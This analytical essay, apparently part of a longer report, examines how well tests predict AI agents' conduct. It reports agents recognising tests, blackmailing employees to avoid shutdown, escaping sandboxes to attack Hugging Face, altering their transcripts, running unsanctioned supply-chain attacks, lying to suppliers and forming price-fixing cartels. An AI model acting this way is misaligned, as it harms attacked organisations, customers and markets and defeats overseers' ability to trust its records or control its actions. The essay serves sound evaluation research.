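Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers about described situations are poor evidence of how an agent will act. In one of their examples, from a collection of safety tests called TrustLLM, a model is told that it is babysitting and must choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping them safe. A model can easily work out which option the tester wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young put the paired questions from *Utility Engineering*, which larger models answered consistently, in the same category.

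Anyone who forecasts from such answers assumes that they also hold for an agent built on the language model. An agent also has a scaffold, or harness, around the model. A question to the cash agent might state in one paragraph that the fund is failing and offer two options. In a real failure, the agent would have to notice the problem among emails, account feeds and a long notice from the fund. Nobody would list its options, and it would see the result of each step before taking the next. Its scaffold might also make it write plans and keep notes, so its actions one day would affect what it did the next.

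Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which language models usually refused harmful requests but agents built on the same models often carried them out. In another experiment, standard training made a badly behaved model answer well in chat without fixing its behaviour in agent tasks. A model's answers can also change with the wording of a question, as they do in tests of ability. If a model answers "withdraw" to one version of a question and "hold" to another, at least one answer wrongly predicts what it would do.

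Some of the other evidence is less relevant because it concerns ability rather than behaviour. For example, giving one model tools raised its accuracy on a set of questions to 27.3%, while a similar model without tools scored 3.9%.

The best reply to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young is that a questionnaire can be useful even if its answers aren't literally true. A personality test works if people who give more extraverted answers tend to act more extraverted. Likewise, a questionnaire about caution would help the treasurer choose between five agents if those with the most cautious answers were usually the most careful with money. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that whether answers predict behaviour is an open empirical question, and they call their own evidence preliminary. Still, the treasurer shouldn't assume the correlation exists. A company could check by asking its agents what they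 would do on twenty difficult mornings and then staging those mornings.

### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Staging a crisis avoids relying on what an agent says about itself, but the agent may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They used records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, and asked each model questions such as whether an interaction was meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance.

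The models' AUROC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the company's older ones, although Opus 4.6 is also larger than Haiku 4.5. The measurement depends partly on which model wrote the session, since every model rated real sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than sessions written by other models.

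These scores are for models that a tester has asked to look for signs of a test. A model might be able to tell tests from real use but never think about it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured both in GPT-5.2 at OpenAI, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. When asked to classify records of its own behaviour, the model labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of test and 5.4% of those from real conversations. It seemed to recognise most of the tests from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. In 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims), GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly, without being asked, that it was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations.

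A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. It may behave well because it thinks somebody is checking, or badly because it thinks that nothing in a simulation has consequences. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on safety tests by altering the parts of its internal state associated with awareness. This is good evidence that awareness causes some of the difference in behaviour.

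A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may also affect its behaviour. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models frame tests in several ways that have different effects on behaviour, so reducing a model's total awareness of being tested isn't a reliable way to get accurate results. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

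Suppose the cash agent exceeds its authority on 8% of the difficult mornings it takes to be real and on 1% of those it takes to be tests. It recognises 95% of staged mornings as tests and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests. On staged mornings, the treasurer will measure a rate of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 8%, or 1.35%. On real mornings the rate will be 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 8%, or 7.65%, which is nearly six times as high, and staging more mornings would only make the 1.35% estimate more precise.

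### Staging a temptation

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) is a widely reported example of a staged test. According to Anthropic's summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), the study placed 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated scenarios where they had enough autonomy to act and faced an obstacle to their goals or a threat of shutdown. Some models resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage, although they would normally refuse harmful requests and the users had asked for nothing harmful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that, in the worst cases, agents blackmailed employees in 96% of runs to avoid being shut down.

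The 96% rate is the highest in the study, not the average, and it applies only to a situation that researchers designed so that causing harm would serve the model's goal. The study doesn't measure how often such situations arise in real use. If they arose in one run in a million, and agents resorted to blackmail in 96% of those runs, there would be about one case of blackmail per million runs. The models may also have recognised the scenarios as artificial, as GPT-5.2 did with nearly all of the scheming tests that Williams and colleagues ran.

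Models from every major provider in the study misbehaved in some scenario, so a quirk of one company's training can't explain the results. The cash agent's developers might reasonably test it on a simulated morning when it can pay wages on time only by breaking a rule, even though they expect such mornings to be very rare.

Later models make such tests harder to interpret. Li and colleagues note that during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80%. A low rate of misconduct in a model like this might mean that training improved its conduct or that it became better at spotting tests.

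Later models also break rules in tests. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, said that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defines cheating as taking an action that is prohibited or outside the task's scope in order to achieve the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, their answers often did not acknowledge the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. This is another reason to be wary of an agent's account of its own conduct.

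### Failures too rare for a test to show

Even a test that no agent can recognise may be too small to rule out rare failures. Suppose the supplier of the cash agent runs 10,000 tests that are independent and fully representative of real use, and the agent never moves money without permission. Just as fifty failed forgeries were consistent with a success rate of nearly 6%, this result is consistent with a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, because an agent with that rate would still pass every test about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05). If customers ran such an agent 10 million times a day, it would move money without permission about 3,000 times a day.

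The true rate could also be zero, but the supplier would need about 30 million clean tests to get the upper limit down to one failure a day. The same uncertainty matters much less to a single company whose agent runs once every working day, because a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean one failure in about 13 years. A treasurer and a regulator could therefore reasonably reach different decisions from the same clean result.

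Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to forecast rare behaviours from fewer tests than would normally be needed. They estimate the probability that each query produces the behaviour, rather than only counting failures. This probability may be well above zero for a few queries and tiny for the rest. The largest probability in a sample tends to grow predictably as the sample gets bigger, so they can extrapolate it to the much larger number of queries in real use.

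For example, the riskiest of 100 queries might have a one in a million chance of making the cash agent move money without permission. If the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance, the tests will probably contain no failures. But if the trend continues, the riskiest of 10 million queries will cause a failure one time in ten. These numbers are invented, but predicting from 10,000 queries to 10 million is realistic. Jones and colleagues could predict when several undesirable behaviours would emerge at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

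The forecaster has to name the behaviour in advance and assume that the trend will continue and that real queries will resemble the test queries. A bank failure could produce messages unlike any in the sample. The cash agent adds another difficulty, because its worst decision might result from a month of earlier steps rather than one unlucky query.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to make the test resemble real use. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misconduct, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about its tools. They used the share of bad replies in the test as their forecast of the share in real use. After the new model's release, they ran the same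 checks on its real conversations.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after the model's release. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real ones.

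When a rate of misconduct changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. Its forecasts of the rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual figures. Even that could be too imprecise for a treasurer, who might prepare for one unauthorised transfer a year when five will occur.

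A much simpler forecast, that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one, did nearly as well. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. Replaying was more useful when behaviour had changed, and did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half. The treasurer would probably not need an elaborate test to learn that a slightly updated cash agent will behave much like the old one, but the test is most valuable when the update has changed the agent's behaviour.

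The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the replay environment and the real one, not from changes in what people asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even small technical differences can therefore affect a forecast more than a change in customers' requests.

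Rates of misconduct also varied while a model was in use, and in the median category they varied more during that time than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed its standing instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. If so, a forecast about the cash agent would become out of date whenever somebody rewrote its instructions.

The main study left out business customers and developers who connect a model to their own software, as a company running a cash agent probably would. Agents are harder to replay because their actions change things outside the conversation. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of the software tools. When the imitating model had access to the original files and past tool responses, a model asked to pick out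 the real session chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

A bank's software might be as easy to imitate as a programmer's. Other investors would be harder to imitate, because if the earlier agent didn't withdraw, the record doesn't show how they would have reacted to a withdrawal. Replays can also miss rare disasters. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, replaying a million gives only about a 10% chance of finding it.

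### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when some of them attacked systems outside the test. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a given weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden code. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, and it ran with fewer safeguards than the models OpenAI offers to customers.

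A forecaster could have concluded from the models' capabilities that such an attack might be possible, but the agents' reasons for it were much harder to foresee. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had already worked out how to get the hidden codes by cheating. They believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. To predict it, an observer who knew that the agents wanted a passing score would also have needed to know about this false belief, just as Bellot and colleagues' observer needs to know what a medical AI believes about a drug.

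The tasks contributed to the attack. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up and that some took greater risks the longer they worked. A cash agent that had to find £2 million by Friday would be in a similar position if the money didn't exist.

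The rate of misconduct depends on which agents are counted. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which exchanged messages without permission and about 700 of which joined the attack. The attackers were therefore between 0.7% and 3.5% of all the agents, but 58% of those that had communicated. The lower figure is closer to an agent's chance of joining when it started work, and the higher figure is closer to its chance once it had found the others.

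Neither percentage would give a reliable forecast for another group of agents, because these agents influenced one another. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this was unauthorised, but it proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and one objected to a plan to email the owner of a dataset. The calculation for 10,000 clean tests assumes that each run is independent, so it doesn't apply to agents that can persuade one another.

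The records of the attack were also imperfect. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran, although all the cases METR saw were small. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on AI systems that it describes as often unreliable. Anyone who forecasts an agent's behaviour from its records needs to consider whether the agent could have altered them.

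Earlier behaviour gave a more specific warning than capability did. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. In late May, one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access, as well as messages between agents, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant these observations were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

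After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when a model ran with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and the remaining rate isn't necessarily negligible. But the result is strong evidence that a model's surroundings affect its conduct, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found with prompts. A treasurer who read only about the attack would overestimate the danger from a well-restricted agent, but testing only the restricted version would show little about how the agent would behave without the restrictions.

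Specialists had trouble guessing what had happened even after the first public reports. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she got wrong before joining METR's investigation. She expected that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted the answer keys. She hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to make a serious effort to alter their transcripts.

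### Other incidents in 2026

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), an error had left another company's testing environment connected to the internet. Anthropic was testing the models' skill at cyberattacks, so it had reason to think they might have some. But it was wrong about the testing environment, and forecasting the models' abilities correctly wouldn't have fixed that mistake.

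In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files. The case shows that an agent can do this to a real government system, but estimating how often agents do it would require a count of all the comparable runs in which they stayed within their limits.

Unclear instructions may explain some of what agents did. In trials by AISI in July, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while trying to get into a simulated network. OpenAI reports that the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. The agents also had live internet access, but nobody had explicitly told them how they were allowed to use it. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. A company that gives a cash agent access to a second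 bank account should specify whether the agent may use that account in an emergency.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

AISI later used a simulation to measure how often models attack targets outside their instructions, in this case by tampering with software that other people rely on (a software supply chain attack). GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, Help Net Security reported in September. Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic.

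AISI measured these rates with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off, so they are not rates for ordinary use. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra proposed an unauthorised attack after AISI had given it a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI thinks the main limitation is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

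The percentages are also less reliable if they come from only a few runs. The percentages would fit 48 runs per model, for example, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and three by Sol. The 95% ranges would then be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. Astra would probably still be the model that attacks more often, but the claim that it does so almost five times as often would be much less certain.

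The comparison mixes capability with propensity because AISI's figures count completed attacks and leave out failed attempts. In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built as its hardest hacking test. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Suppose both models had tried a supply chain attack in 30% of runs. If Astra succeeded in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%, their rates of completed attacks would be 29.1% and 6.3%. Models with the same propensity to attack could therefore produce nearly the observed gap.

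AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities, such as deceiving developers with fake identities, at a higher rate than the older models. This makes it more likely that the models differ in willingness, but some of these activities also require skill. A fairer comparison would count every attempt, however clumsy, and give the models tasks they were equally able to do.

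OpenAI's test ranked the models in the opposite order. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a version of ExploitGym to measure whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its assigned scope. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results of 48.2% for Sol without its production safeguards and 0.0% for Astra.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
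| AISI's Zero Energy | Breaking into a network as instructed | 0% | 100% of completed runs |
| AISI's simulated supply chain | Completing an attack outside the instructions | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's version of ExploitGym | Going beyond the assigned target | 48.2% | 0.0% |

Astra was a more capable attacker than Sol, but it behaved much better than Sol in one test and much worse in another. OpenAI had responded to the incident by training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. That training may have worked in situations like the incident but not in AISI's simulation. Astra may also have recognised OpenAI's test, or been able to solve more of the tasks without leaving its scope. These explanations would lead to different forecasts, and the percentages don't show which is right.

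Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement omitted the independent findings, which appeared in a longer accompanying document. A buyer who read only the announcement could have got the wrong impression. OpenAI also says that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office tasks. Those tasks are closer to the cash agent's work than a cyberattack is, so the treasurer should give this result more weight, although it comes from the company that sells the model.

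Tests based on past incidents seem to help. OpenAI reports that when it improved a model's results on tests derived from real failures, the model also behaved more safely in use. AISI also found earlier incidents valuable for designing its simulation. But tests based on a cash agent's past failures could still miss new kinds, and AISI called finding failures that no previous model has shown an urgent open question.

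Even forecasts of capability can be badly wrong. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. The test was easier than AISI intended because an error gave the models too much access at the start, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was defending the network. Still, any bank whose plans assumed that attackers would lack this ability until 2027 would have had to revise them.

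In September Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, about two weeks before AISI published its December results. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's statement that the released model had stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may well have prevented harm, but it also means nobody can compare the model's behaviour in those internal tests with its behaviour in public use.

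## Experiments with AI agents that run shops, set prices and trade

Breaking into computers is very different from managing a company's cash. Some experiments come closer, because their agents buy stock, set prices or trade with one another for weeks or simulated months. Many also end with a bank balance, which is a rough measure of skill. The treasurer can check whether that balance would have helped predict how the agents behaved along the way.

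### A shop in an office

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, the agent's instructions said that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices, chat with customers and email a wholesaler. Andon Labs played the wholesaler, and people restocked the fridge.

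The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But it passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, told customers for a time to pay into an account that didn't exist, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Staff also talked it into discounts. When one of them pointed out that almost all its customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end the discount codes, but offered them again within days. For about a day, it claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

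A test of business knowledge might not have predicted the discounts, since Claudius could explain what was wrong with them. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests. This propensity loses money when the model runs a shop, even though it is useful in a chat assistant.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, describes a shop that did better than in the first. Claudius, the agent running it, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, had a customer database, and could always see what it had paid for its stock. It reported to another agent, "Seymour Cash", which acted as chief executive. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents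 used the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. Anthropic thinks that procedures, such as making Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them, helped more than adding Seymour Cash did.

Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the more capable models, because the tools and instructions also changed and staff had begun to tire of haggling. Some of the remaining mistakes happened because the agents didn't use an ability they had. For example, they were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until a member of staff told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. Claudius could have used its web browser to check whether the contract was legal.

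### A simulated year of business

Unlike a real shop, a simulation can give two models the same customers. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, reliable ones may go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent is told that profit is its primary goal and that only its final bank balance counts.

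GPT-6 Astra had the highest average in September 2026, at $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn $63,000, about four times as much.

Runs of the same model can differ considerably. Claude Opus 5's balance averaged $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7's averaged $10,937 ± $1,181, over only five runs each, so their order could easily reverse if Andon Labs repeated the test. GPT-5.6 Terra earned less, at $7,343 ± $373, but because its runs varied less, a forecast of its balance would usually be more accurate. In the original 2025 version of the test, every model had some runs that went badly wrong, according to Steel, a site that collects benchmark results.

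A setting meant to bring out more of a model's ability can make it perform worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 at its maximum reasoning setting. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, and in one run paid over $9,000 for a "membership". It did much better with less reasoning. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to summarise its history more often and forgot more.

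Skill at another task does not guarantee skill at running a shop. Claude Fable 5 had the best result on Blueprint-Bench, another Andon Labs test, but earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning. Its successor, Fable 5.2, came 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation, recalled details from the paper about it, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. It also placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount. If suspicion caused the small orders, its score understates what it would earn in a shop it believed was real.

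### Scores and honesty

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents' machines at the same location. The agents can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers both versions of the test. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up. The table adds two earlier models for comparison.

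| Model | Average balance when alone | Dealings with suppliers | Price-fixing in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied about a quote and kept goods it had not paid for | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competing quotes | Proposed or joined it in all six games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied about quotes and hid duplicate deliveries | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied about quotes and past prices | None |
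| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Cited real prices | None |

A model's balance is a poor guide to its honesty. GPT-6 Astra earned only about 8% more than GPT-6 Sol, but Andon Labs never saw Astra lie, while Sol was the first GPT model it had seen lie to suppliers. Whether a model commits one kind of misconduct also doesn't predict whether it will commit another. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but it also multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged those amounts. Its skill at arithmetic made the lie more convincing but didn't determine whether it would lie.

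A general test of honesty may not be enough to predict how an agent will behave in business. According to an article summarised by TechFeed, Anthropic had said days before the Arena results that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, because the Arena rewards only money and gives an agent many chances to gain from a lie. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. Claudius, an older Claude model that worked among real colleagues, was by contrast too generous.

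### How punishment keeps prices high

Agents that share a location would all earn more if none of them cut prices, but each can gain by undercutting the rest. Suppose agents A and B run machines side by side. If both charge a high price, each earns $100 a day, and if both charge a low price, each earns $60. If only one cuts its price, it earns $150 and the other earns $30. Whenever A cuts its price, B charges the low price for two days and then returns to the high one.

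| Day | What happens | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cuts its price | $150 | $30 |
| 2 | B cuts too | $60 | $60 |
| 3 | Both stay low | $60 | $60 |
| 4 | Both return to the high price | $100 | $100 |

A earns $370 over the four days but would have earned $400 if it had left its price alone. The cut earned A an extra $50 on the first day and cost it $40 on each of the next two. If B had punished A for only one day, A would have gained $10. The price war also costs B money while it lasts, but if B ignored the cut, A could keep undercutting it every day.

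The threat works only on an agent that cares about the future. If each day's profit counts for δ times as much as the previous day's, even a permanent price war deters a cut only when

100/(1 − δ) ≥ 150 + 60δ/(1 − δ)

The left side is the value of keeping the high price forever, and the right side is the value of undercutting for one day followed by low prices. The condition simplifies to δ ≥ 5/9, so an agent that values tomorrow's profit at less than about 56% of today's will cut its price.

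A and B never need to exchange a message. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed that simple learning programs can discover strategies of this kind by trial and error. Each program kept a table of values, Q(s, p), for charging price p after the prices s of the previous round. After every round it updated the entry it had just used:

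Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)Q(s, p) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, α is the speed of learning, and the last term is the value of the best price p′ in the new situation s′. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, but their profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, which in the example would be $88 to $96 a day. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both prices then rose back over several rounds. This is good evidence that the programs had learned to punish price cuts and hadn't merely failed to learn to compete.

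Earlier pricing algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, too many for a real shop. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using GPT-4, which could already reason about prices. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, and let it see past prices and leave notes for its next round. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds. The researchers had first checked that GPT-4 could find the best price when it had no competitor, which showed that it could set prices sensibly but not whether it would undercut a rival or keep prices high alongside one.

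### Cartels in the Arena

Arena agents can write to each other, so they can agree on prices openly. Opus 4.8 accepted one proposal to do so and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often stated agent B's rule as a threat, telling other agents it would start a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed prices.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Part of the gap may be because Fable 5 sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, but its rate of emails about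 coordination was also more than twice as high.

In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, then considered presenting it as "market stabilization". A test of whether it understood competition law would therefore have been falsely reassuring. But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it.

Price-fixing was not associated with winning. Fable 5 finished behind both its competitors. In a later round, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while its GPT rival broke two and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, broke one. A cartel can't keep prices high for long when its members keep cheating, and Opus 5 ended with about $7,000, compared with the GPT model's $7,400.

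### Traders that hold back

Traders in financial markets can collude by trading less. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110, and every share they buy raises the price by 5 cents. If each buys 70 shares, the price rises to $107 and each makes $210. If each buys only 50, the price rises to $105 and each makes $250. But if one buys 70 while the other buys 50, the one who buys more makes $280 and the other makes $200. As with a high price for cola, restraint benefits both traders but is hard to sustain, because each can make more by abandoning it.

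In a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated informed traders that learn by trial and error. Without communicating, the traders earned more than they would have under competition, in two different ways. Dou and colleagues call one of these "artificial intelligence". It occurred when other investors' random trades moved the price little, so an unusual price revealed that somebody had bought too much, and the traders responded by trading aggressively for a while.

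When there is a lot of random trading, prices can't reveal that a program has cheated by trading aggressively, yet the programs still held back. An aggressive trade sometimes loses a lot through bad luck, and a program that lowers its estimate of the strategy after such a loss may not try it often enough to learn that it was a good one. If all the programs learn with this bias, they all trade cautiously, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". A more capable learner might avoid the error and compete harder, but in a market with less random trading it might also get better at punishing cheats. Greater capability could therefore move prices in either direction.

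When the programs hold back, prices reflect less of what informed traders know, which also harms people other than the traders in the experiment. The programs send no messages that a regulator could read.

### Agents that buy, lend and make promises

Most of these agents compete as sellers or traders. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which some agents shop for people and others sell for businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves certain dishes, compare offers and pay. With ideal search results, the best models made close to the best possible purchases. But every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, so sellers gained 10 to 30 times more from replying quickly than from having a better product. An agent that is good at comparing offers may therefore still accept the first one without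 waiting for others. If the cash agent did the same, it would put the company's money in whichever fund replied first.

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether agents would trade without being given a market. They created 24 small worlds, each with six identical agents running on either GPT or DeepSeek models. An agent starts with 38 units of energy, uses 3 a day plus a little for each call to the model, and stops permanently when it runs out. Three hacking exercises a day yield 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents can talk, vote for a leader and give each other energy, but they have no instructions to lend, share or keep their word.

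In a trial world without paid work, the agents sent 83 messages but transferred no energy. With work available, agents in the 12 main worlds made 86 transfers. Of the 34 that went to agents with too little energy to cover the next day's charge, 30 let the recipient continue past that charge. Some transfers were loans that the borrower repaid. Agents in two of the 12 worlds made no transfers, although they had the same tools.

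Giving leaders authority increased inequality even though the agents were equal in ability. In half of the main worlds the elected leader assigned the exercises, and in the other half a computer assigned them at random. On a scale where 0 is perfect equality, Zhang and Shang found that inequality in work and energy was 0.085 higher when leaders assigned the exercises (p = 0.025). One candidate promised a voter an exercise, won the election, gave the work to others and later admitted breaking the promise.

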